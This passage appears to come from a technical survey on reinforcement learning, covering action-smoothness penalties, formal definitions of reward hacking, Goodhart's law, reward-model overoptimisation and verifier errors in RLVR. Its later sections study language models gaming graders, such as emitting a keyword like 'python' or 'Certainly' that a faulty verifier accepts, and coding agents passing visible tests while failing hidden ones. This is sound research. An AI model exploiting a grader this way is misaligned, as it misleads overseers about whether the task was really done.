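Without a penalty for changing the command, hopping and resting are equally good, and which one the agent learns depends on chance during training. Any positive penalty makes resting better. But starting and stopping the motor also changes the command, by 2 in total, so above a penalty of 19.5 the best policy is never to move.

This limit depends on the starting distance. From 1.5 cm away, moving saves less, so doing nothing is best at any charge above 10. With a charge of 15, the carriage would therefore correct an error of 2.5 cm but ignore one of 1.5 cm, which a designer who tested only large movements would not notice.

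As with the penalty for breaking the vase, potential-based shaping can't supply this penalty, so a designer has to choose its size carefully. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), such terms often require substantial tuning. For example, Neuroflight's designers tuned the rewards heavily for smooth control, but its agents still oscillated in simulation and oscillated more on the real drone.

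### Do charges backfire under sparse rewards?

Ahn and colleagues mention a more serious objection, that penalties in the reward can *increase* oscillation when the task's reward is sparse. They cite three papers for this, the earliest by Chen and colleagues.

That paper studies discrete actions, such as changing lanes or braking in a driving simulator. It measures oscillation as the share of steps on which the agent's action differs from the previous one. Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every such change during training, then tested the agents without this penalty. In the Two-Way task, where the agent receives up to 0.8 for high speed, the penalty reduced oscillation for all three algorithms they tried. In Intersection, where the only reward is 5 for arriving, they call the penalty's effect "counterproductive". They conjecture that the penalty conflicted with the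 sparse reward and led the policies to a poor local optimum.

A short argument shows that the *best* policy can't be to blame. Let $R(\pi)$ be a policy's return without the charge and $C(\pi)$ its discounted number of action changes. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy without a charge and $\pi_1$ the best policy with a charge of $\lambda$. Then

$$R(\pi_1) - \lambda C(\pi_1) \ge R(\pi_0) - \lambda C(\pi_0) \quad\text{and}\quad R(\pi_0) \ge R(\pi_1),$$

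which together give $C(\pi_1) \le C(\pi_0)$. A charge on changes never makes more changes optimal, whether the task's reward is sparse or dense. If agents really switched more because of the charge, something went wrong in learning, as Chen and colleagues suppose.

It is less clear that sparse reward was the reason. Before an agent first reaches the goal in Intersection, the charge is the only feedback it gets, and the easiest way to avoid the charge is to repeat one action forever. That should lead to poor driving with *little* oscillation. Two other explanations are possible:

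- The standard agents did not receive their previous action as an input, so they could not tell which actions would incur the charge. This was also true in Two-Way, though, where the charge worked.
- The measure is a share of steps. An agent that changes its action 4 times in 20 steps scores 0.2, but one that changes it 3 times and crashes after 10 steps scores 0.3.

The two tasks differ in layout and traffic as well as rewards, and Chen and colleagues tried only one size of penalty. Their experiment is good evidence that a penalty that helps in one task can hurt in another, but weak evidence for a general rule about sparse rewards. A proper test would train agents on the same road with both kinds of reward, several sizes of penalty, and the previous action among the inputs. Ahn and colleagues repeat the claim but don't include a reward penalty among the methods they compare.

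### Smoothing the policy itself

Mysore and colleagues left the reward alone and put the penalty into the formula that training uses to adjust the policy. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), maximises

$$J - \lambda_T \,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\, \|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\|.$$

$J$ is the usual objective. The first penalty, weighted by $\lambda_T$, is *temporal* and compares the commands at two successive states. The second, weighted by $\lambda_S$, is *spatial* and compares the command at a state with the command at $\bar s_t$, a randomly chosen nearby state.

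When the penalty is part of the reward, the agent has to learn from experience how its commands affect later penalties, using estimates of the return that are often inaccurate. The CAPS penalties depend only on the policy network, so the program can calculate directly how to adjust the network to reduce them. But a policy that always sends the same command makes both penalties zero, so CAPS has the same problem as the carriage if the penalty weights are too large.

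On the drone, Mysore and colleagues compared five controllers in real flight:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Smoothness score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

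CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, and all ten of its agents were fit to fly, but its tracking error was larger. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the penalty out of the reward, because the CAPS agents also trained on a much simpler reward, made up of the tracking error and a term for minimum thrust.

Chen and colleagues chose a different route, which they call *policy inertia*. An ordinary policy proposes an action, and a second network decides how strongly to favour the previous action instead:

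$$\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t, a_{t-1}) = \mu\,\delta(a_{t-1}) + (1-\mu)\,\pi^{\text{core}}(\cdot\,|\,s_t)$$

The agent repeats its previous action with probability $\mu$, which depends on the state and that action, and otherwise follows its ordinary policy. If the ordinary policy would switch half the time, a $\mu$ of 0.8 reduces that to one step in ten. The policy network and the network that sets $\mu$ both train on the task's own reward, so the latter can learn to allow a lane change when it's needed.

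Chen and colleagues prove that for any ordinary policy there is some $\mu$ that gives at least as high a return with no more oscillation. This guarantee is weak, since setting $\mu$ to zero everywhere already satisfies it. The experiments are more informative, and show that the method oscillated much less than standard SAC at a similar return across four driving tasks and four Atari games. Some of that difference may be due to the entropy bonus, which in the driving tasks was only a tenth as strong for the combined policy as for standard SAC.

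A larger family of methods limits how sensitive the policy is to its input. The limit usually applies to the policy's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. *TACO* (2025), on acrobatic drone flight, sets a limit for each layer of the network. The limits multiply, so four layers with a limit of 1.5 each allow the output to change about five times as much as the input (before scaling). *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) also limits each layer's weights, because penalising the policy's sensitivity directly takes so much memory that researchers may have to run fewer simulations at once. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* uses a direct penalty, but reduces the computing resources needed with a simpler type of network.

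These limits address noise well, but they restrict every reaction, including those the task requires. In the comparison by Ahn and colleagues, LipsNet++, which combines such a limit with a trainable filter on the observations, lowered the average return of PPO agents in a lunar-landing task from 221 to 135. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) applies a narrower constraint, which compares the command in each state only with the average command over the states that could have followed the previous state.

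Engineers often filter the commands before they reach the motors. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, call this effective and common in robotics, but warn that the policy's raw outputs can oscillate even more when a filter is used. A filter's output also depends on past commands, so if the agent can't observe them, the task is no longer a Markov decision process from its point of view. Mysore and colleagues added filters to an already trained controller in their simple tracking task, and one filter caused a complete loss of control. Li and van Kampen had better results in simulated flight, where both a low-pass filter and a temporal penalty reduced the size and frequency of the control actions.

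### Raising the penalty gradually

Ahn and colleagues ask whether the spatial penalty is necessary. Their method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), keeps only the temporal penalty and increases its weight linearly from zero to $\lambda$ during training.

The reason for the slow start is that a strong penalty makes it hard for an untrained agent to discover which movements earn reward. Doing almost nothing is smooth, and the agent doesn't yet know of anything better. If it learns to walk first, the penalty can then smooth a gait that already works. Ahn and colleagues tested this with SAC on Ant, averaging over ten training runs:

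| Temporal penalty | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| Half strength throughout | 3,129 | 0.532 |
| Full strength throughout | 2,572 | 0.290 |
| Rising to full strength (CATS) | 4,251 | 0.557 |

CATS cut the smoothness score by 76%. (Mysore and colleagues used a different scale, so their scores can't be compared with these.) The higher return is less certain, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (±675 without a penalty and ±471 with CATS). Gradually increasing the penalty gave a higher return than either constant penalty in five of six combinations of robot and algorithm. The exception was Ant with PPO, where the half-strength penalty did slightly better.

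In that exception, PPO on Ant, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 91% and raised the return from 1,411 to 2,973, and here the intervals are far apart. Removing the oscillation could not have doubled the return if oscillation had been the best behaviour under the reward function, so in this case the fault lay in the optimisation.

A purely temporal penalty would seem to offer no protection against noise, because it compares only states that follow one another. Ahn and colleagues prove that it does more than that. Take two states $u$ and $v$ that can both lead to the same next state $s'$. The penalty pulls the commands at $u$ and $v$ toward the command at $s'$, and so toward each other. If $L_T$ is the average squared difference between successive commands, and $L_S$ the average squared difference between commands at states that share a next state, then

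$$L_S \le 2L_T.$$

The proof uses the facts that the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, and that the variance is never more than the average squared distance to any fixed point, such as the command at $s'$. For example, if the commands at two equally likely states are 0.2 and 0.6, and the command at $s'$ is 0.3, then $L_T$ is 0.05 and $L_S$ is 0.08, which is below the limit of $2L_T = 0.10$.

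The proposition covers states that share a next state, but sensor noise moves the agent's observation to nearby states. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often lead to the same next state. In their experiments, CATS agents were about as insensitive to noise as agents with an explicit spatial penalty, except with SAC on the lunar lander. On Hopper and a two-legged robot, CATS agents acted more smoothly and received more reward than unpenalised agents at every noise level.

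CATS reduced the smoothness score by an average of 63% across all ten combinations of task and algorithm. It also added the least training time of the methods compared, about 20%. However, Ahn and colleagues tuned only CATS and LipsNet++ and took the settings for the other methods from earlier work, so part of CATS's lead over those methods may come from the tuning.

They also tried the method on a real robot arm, with one policy per method and no penalty in the reward. The arm had to move to a target and stay close to it for a second. In simulation, unpenalised PPO agents stayed within 10 cm every time, but on the real arm the selected policy did so for only 3 of 36 targets, because it kept swinging. CAPS succeeded for 18 targets and CATS for 26. CATS stayed within 5 cm for only 6 targets, though its agents always did so in simulation, so most of the loss of precision on the real arm remained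 after the oscillation had gone. In a second task, the arm had to put down a cube but didn't need to hold still afterwards. PPO succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, CAPS in 6 and CATS in 5, which is too few attempts to tell the methods apart.

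## When a higher proxy reward means a worse result

The boat that circled in the lagoon earned more proxy reward than it could have earned by racing, and never finished the race. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into the first formal definition of reward hacking. Take a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

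$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then counts as progress in training but makes the result worse. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

### Three ways to clean a house

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the robot has only three policies, and the designer considers two proxies that leave out part of the task:

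| Policy | True return | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because if the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, the proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while the true return falls from 2 to 1. The other proxy is unhackable because it ties the last two policies but never reverses the true order. It remains unhackable if the robot can clean any combination of rooms.

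A proxy can also ignore differences in importance. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 per room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, cleaning more rooms always gives a better result. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone, but is worth only 2.5.

### Why random policies remove the exceptions

Now suppose the robot chooses at random, cleaning all three rooms one day in four and only the attic on other days. Its average true return is 1.5, and its average return under the attic-and-bedroom proxy is 1.25. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day gives a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1, so the random policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return. The proxy was safe for the three fixed policies, but adding this random policy makes it hackable.

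The same construction works in general. If two rewards are unhackable and each distinguishes between at least some policies, one policy is best under both and one is worst under both. Mixing these two policies can produce any return in between. Any other policy therefore has the same true return as a mixture that picks the best policy with some probability $\alpha$, and the same proxy return as a mixture that picks it with some probability $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. For the bedroom-and-kitchen policy, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0, so the halfway mixture picks the best policy with probability 0.25, which is the one day in four used above. Since the rewards are unhackable, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies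 the same way.

This argument works only if the agent can pick a plan at random and then stick to it. A stationary policy can't do that, because its action probabilities depend only on the current state. In a hallway, a stationary policy that mixes "always left" with "always right" picks a direction again at every step, so the agent moves back and forth.

Skalse and colleagues used a geometric argument for stationary policies. A policy's *visit counts* are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, and its return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count. A policy is therefore a point in a space with one coordinate per state-action pair, and a reward function is a direction in that space. If two reward functions' directions differ in a way that affects returns, some small change in visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.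 The agent can make that change if the policy set contains an *open set*, meaning a policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities.

When the set of policies contains an open set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is *trivial*, giving every policy the same return, or the two are *equivalent*, ranking all policies identically. Potential-based shaping produces an equivalent reward, so the shaped and original rewards are unhackable. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. Restricting it to almost deterministic policies doesn't help either.

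If a designer starts with a finite set of policies and gradually turns the direction of the true reward until two policies swap places in the ranking, the two tie at the point where they swap. The reward at that point is neither equivalent to the true reward nor hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial reward of this kind always exists for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment.

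*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the visit counts always lie on one line, and a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or tie them, which makes the reward trivial.

### What hackability leaves open

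Under this definition, rewards are hackable if a bad change of policy exists, regardless of how much the change lowers true return or whether training would ever find it. This includes harmless cases. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle do far more good by solving climate change, which would earn no dishwashing reward. That possibility makes the rewards hackable, but Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and point out that such a policy is very unlikely to turn up in training.

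In the corridor, the progress bonus at $\gamma = 0.9$ is hackable, but it does not make a fully trained agent behave worse. An agent that waits in cell 3 for seven steps and then walks to the goal has a true return of 3.87 and a proxy return of 5.17. Pacing forever has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 5.26, so switching from waiting to pacing is a hack. But walking directly to the goal, which is what the designer wants, has a proxy return of 10.8, higher than either.

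### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed defining reward hacking relative to a starting point called the *base policy*, such as a model of human driving. Designers usually pick a proxy because it correlates with what they want under familiar behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for short journey times if people drive normally. Under the definition, a reward function therefore counts as a proxy only if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over states and actions sampled from the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

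The progress bonus in the corridor is hackable under Skalse's definition, but it cannot be under Laidlaw's, because its best policy is also the best policy for the true reward. The true reward with its sign reversed is also hackable under Skalse's definition, but under Laidlaw's it would not count as a proxy.

Apart from ties, anything hackable in Laidlaw's sense is also hackable in Skalse's, because moving from the base policy to the proxy's best policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore calls Laidlaw's definition less strict. Its drawback is that whether a result counts as hacking depends on the base policy, so a mediocre result counts if the base policy was good but not if the base policy was terrible.

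Laidlaw and colleagues overstate the result when they say that an unhackable proxy in the older sense has to be a multiple of the true reward, because reward shaping and finite policy sets both allow other unhackable proxies. Their practical objection still holds, since few designers can write a reward that ranks every policy correctly.

### How far an agent can safely move

The correlation also gives a bound on the damage. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the *occupancy measure* of a policy, the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. Let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the gains in average true and proxy reward per step over the base policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

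$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true gain is at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375$. If the same proxy gain requires a larger change in behaviour and $\chi^2$ is 9, the lower bound is −1.125, which no longer guarantees an improvement. If the agent does something the base policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite.

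This suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Adding a penalty to limit how far training can push a policy is a form of *regularisation*. Developers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence instead, another measure of the distance between distributions, and apply it to the model's choice of response in each situation.

Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons to prefer their version. First, small changes in action can add up to a large change in state. A controller that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Second, the chi-squared penalty rises faster than the KL divergence for unusual behaviour. If the agent visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy, $\chi^2$ uses the ratio itself, 100,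 while the KL divergence uses its logarithm, about 4.6.

They tested both penalties in five tasks. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
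| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agents did worse than the base policy in every task. In the tomato task, for example, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared to be watered. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference in the insulin task, as expected from the argument about small changes. For the language model, a whole response is a single action, so the two kinds of distribution are the same and the penalties differ only in the choice of divergence. The resulting difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

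These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best in each case, which a designer couldn't identify without the true reward. The bound does give a strength, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, but using it requires an estimate of $r$. To get one, someone would have to judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is easier than judging everything an agent might do. The bound also protects only against doing worse than the base policy, and doesn't guarantee that any policy will do better.

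### Nine faulty rewards and sudden drops

Three of these tasks come from earlier experiments on how an agent's abilities affect reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulators and trained agents of different sizes on each:

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True return fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
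| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | no | no |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
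| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

A proxy reward can be faulty in three ways. It may give the right things the wrong weights, measure something other than the intended quantity, or measure the right quantity over too small an area.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. As the networks grew, the proxy return tended to rise, but the true return fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it dropped sharply at a certain network size. They call such a drop a *phase transition* because the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively.

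In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge while barely disturbing other traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because some cars never arrived. Nothing in the small networks' results suggested this would happen. In later runs by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true return was about 25 times worse than that of the simulated human drivers.

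Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of ability, each in one task:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, the true return first rose with the proxy return and then fell as training went on. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, a fault that had done no harm when only network size varied.
- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded each acceleration command to a multiple of a fixed number. With finer steps, the proxy return stayed about the same but the true return fell.
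- **Observation noise.** In the pandemic task, more testing gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections. The proxy return showed no clear change, and the true return fell slightly.

The last two results are weaker evidence of reward hacking than the change with network size, because the agents lost true reward without gaining proxy reward. The proxy may have rewarded several behaviors equally, and the more precise agents happened to choose a worse one.

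The insulin case depends on what counts as the true reward. The proxy measured the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, while the true reward was the total cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger networks gave safer but more expensive treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but made health the true reward and used a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin. The numbers in both studies are sound, but a reader might not call the safer treatment a failure.

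Pan and colleagues found that, in most cases, proxy and true returns were clearly correlated across runs of the same agent even when the agent was exploiting the proxy, so a strong correlation did not rule out exploitation. The exception was the proxy that rewarded speed on the merging highway, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for much the same proxy because they sampled human-like driving. The choice of sample can therefore determine whether a reward function qualifies as a proxy.

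### Why the true return rises and then falls

The Riverraid result is an example of a common pattern called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains the pattern using the geometry of visit counts. The possible visit counts form a solid shape with flat sides, and training moves the policy through it in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return also rises at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to slide along that side. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true one.

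Suppose a robot can clean up to 1 unit of floor and polish up to 3 units. The proxy gives 1 for each unit of either. The true reward gives 2 for a unit of cleaning and −1 for a unit of polishing, because polishing scratches this floor. Training increases both activities equally until there is nothing left to clean, and then increases only polishing:

| Stage | Cleaning | Polishing | Proxy return | True return |
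|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing left to clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End of training | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The proxy reward was equally wrong from the beginning, but it did no visible harm at first because the robot could still get it by cleaning.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They generated pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair to make proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes drops of any size and comes from random rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a designer's own proxy will fail.

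### A rule for stopping early

In the example, a designer would want to stop when the cleaning runs out. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that needs no exact knowledge of the true reward, only a limit $\theta$ on the angle between it and the proxy. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert.$$

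Here $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts for policy $\pi_i$, and $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. When it falls too low, further training would reduce the return under some reward function within the allowed angle.

For the polishing robot, the angle is about 72 degrees and the right side is 1.34. The first stage gains 2 over a distance of 1.41, or 1.41 per unit, so training continues. The second stage would gain 2 over a distance of 2, or 1 per unit, so training stops before it, at the best point. If the designer had assumed an angle of at most 40 degrees, the right side would be 0.91, which is less than 1, so training would continue and the robot would scratch the floor.

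The rule is also pessimistic. If polishing were in fact worth 1, continuing would raise the true return from 3 to 5, but with a limit of 72 degrees the rule would still stop the robot at 3. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

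The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derived is based on a similar comparison. If the correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is its sine, so their bound is positive only when the proxy gain per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds that sine. They measure distance from the base policy, while the stopping rule uses the distance between successive training steps. In both cases, the worse the proxy might be, the larger the proxy gain needed to justify a given change in behaviour.

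### Learned rewards for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used this model to label the better response in each pair, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

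The gold score rose and then fell, closely following a simple formula. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it was

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning}, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n,$$

where best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a weaker decline.

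"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given KL distance from the initial policy, so it acted like early stopping. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The same curve appears in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described win rates judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length, and correcting for length didn't remove the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but later the model produces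 responses unlike those the proxy was built on, and superficial features dominate the score.

### Do more capable agents exploit proxies more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grew, but later evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same distance from their starting points, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

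*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Nearly all of them did well on the tests they could see while writing a program, but weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of whether the whole program worked. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. The comparison roughly measures capability by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the models may differ in many other ways, including how their developers trained them.

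*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, reward hacking appeared only in models above a certain scale. Two other language models graded these models' reasoning and judged that they could also predict what the automatic evaluator would accept and explain how to exploit its faults. Training to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety behaviour partly kept models from acting on it, so a model that doesn't hack its reward may still know how to.

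These findings are compatible if greater ability helps an agent both to do the task and to exploit the reward. A weak coding model can pass the visible tests with brittle code but can't build the whole program, so more ability narrows the gap between passing the tests and building the program. In the traffic task, small networks already merged well enough, and larger ones found a strategy that scored higher on the proxy. Whether a stronger agent does more harm would then depend on whether the intended task or the exploit is harder to learn. None of these studies varied the two difficulties separately, so this remains a conjecture.

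## Errors in the automatic graders of language models

For many mathematics and coding tasks, a program can check a language model's answer, so developers don't need a reward model fitted to human choices. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains the model with such checks. The model answers a question several times, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. The verifier may be a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests, or it may be another language model. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely.

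The usual algorithms compare answers to the same question. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, training changes its probability according to its *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, that answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If it accepts all four, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

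This calculation depends only on what the verifier accepts, and verifiers make mistakes. A rule-based checker may reject a correct answer because of its format, and a set of tests may miss a bug. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, accepted an incorrect solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only the labels, so the models often listed each example's label instead of stating a rule.

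### Random and systematic errors

A random error doesn't depend on the content of the answer, apart from whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on something in the question or answer, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Suppose a model can respond to hard sums in two ways. It can work out the sum, which gives the correct result 40% of the time, or it can write a stock phrase followed by a wrong number. The table gives the average reward for each under three verifiers:

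| Response | Perfect verifier | Wrong 20% of the time at random | Accepts anything with the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the sum | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Stock phrase and wrong number | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

With random errors, working out the sum still earns more reward on average, so training reinforces it. More generally, if a verifier randomly accepts a fraction $f_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $f_-$ of correct ones, a correct answer earns $1 - f_+ - f_-$ more than a wrong one on average. The errors slow training, but it still goes in the right direction as long as this difference is positive.

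With the systematic error, the stock phrase receives more than twice as much reward as an honest attempt, so the model learns to use it. The verifier's initial error rate would not have revealed this danger. If the model starts out using the phrase in 1% of its answers, the verifier misjudges only that 1%, compared with 20% for the verifier with random errors. By the end of training, the verifier with the systematic error misjudges nearly all answers.

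Systematic rejection is usually less harmful. If a verifier rejects correct answers in a particular format, the model can switch to another format and still solve the problem.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested these cases by adding errors to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters:

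| Error added to the verifier | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of correct ones, at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving at a lower level |
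| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers to a question then received the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. Performance didn't collapse, because approximate arithmetic doesn't interfere with exact arithmetic.

The difference between the two keywords comes from what the model learned along with them. With "Certainly", it started with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program and then gave an arbitrary number as the output. Training reinforced the whole pattern, including the made-up result.

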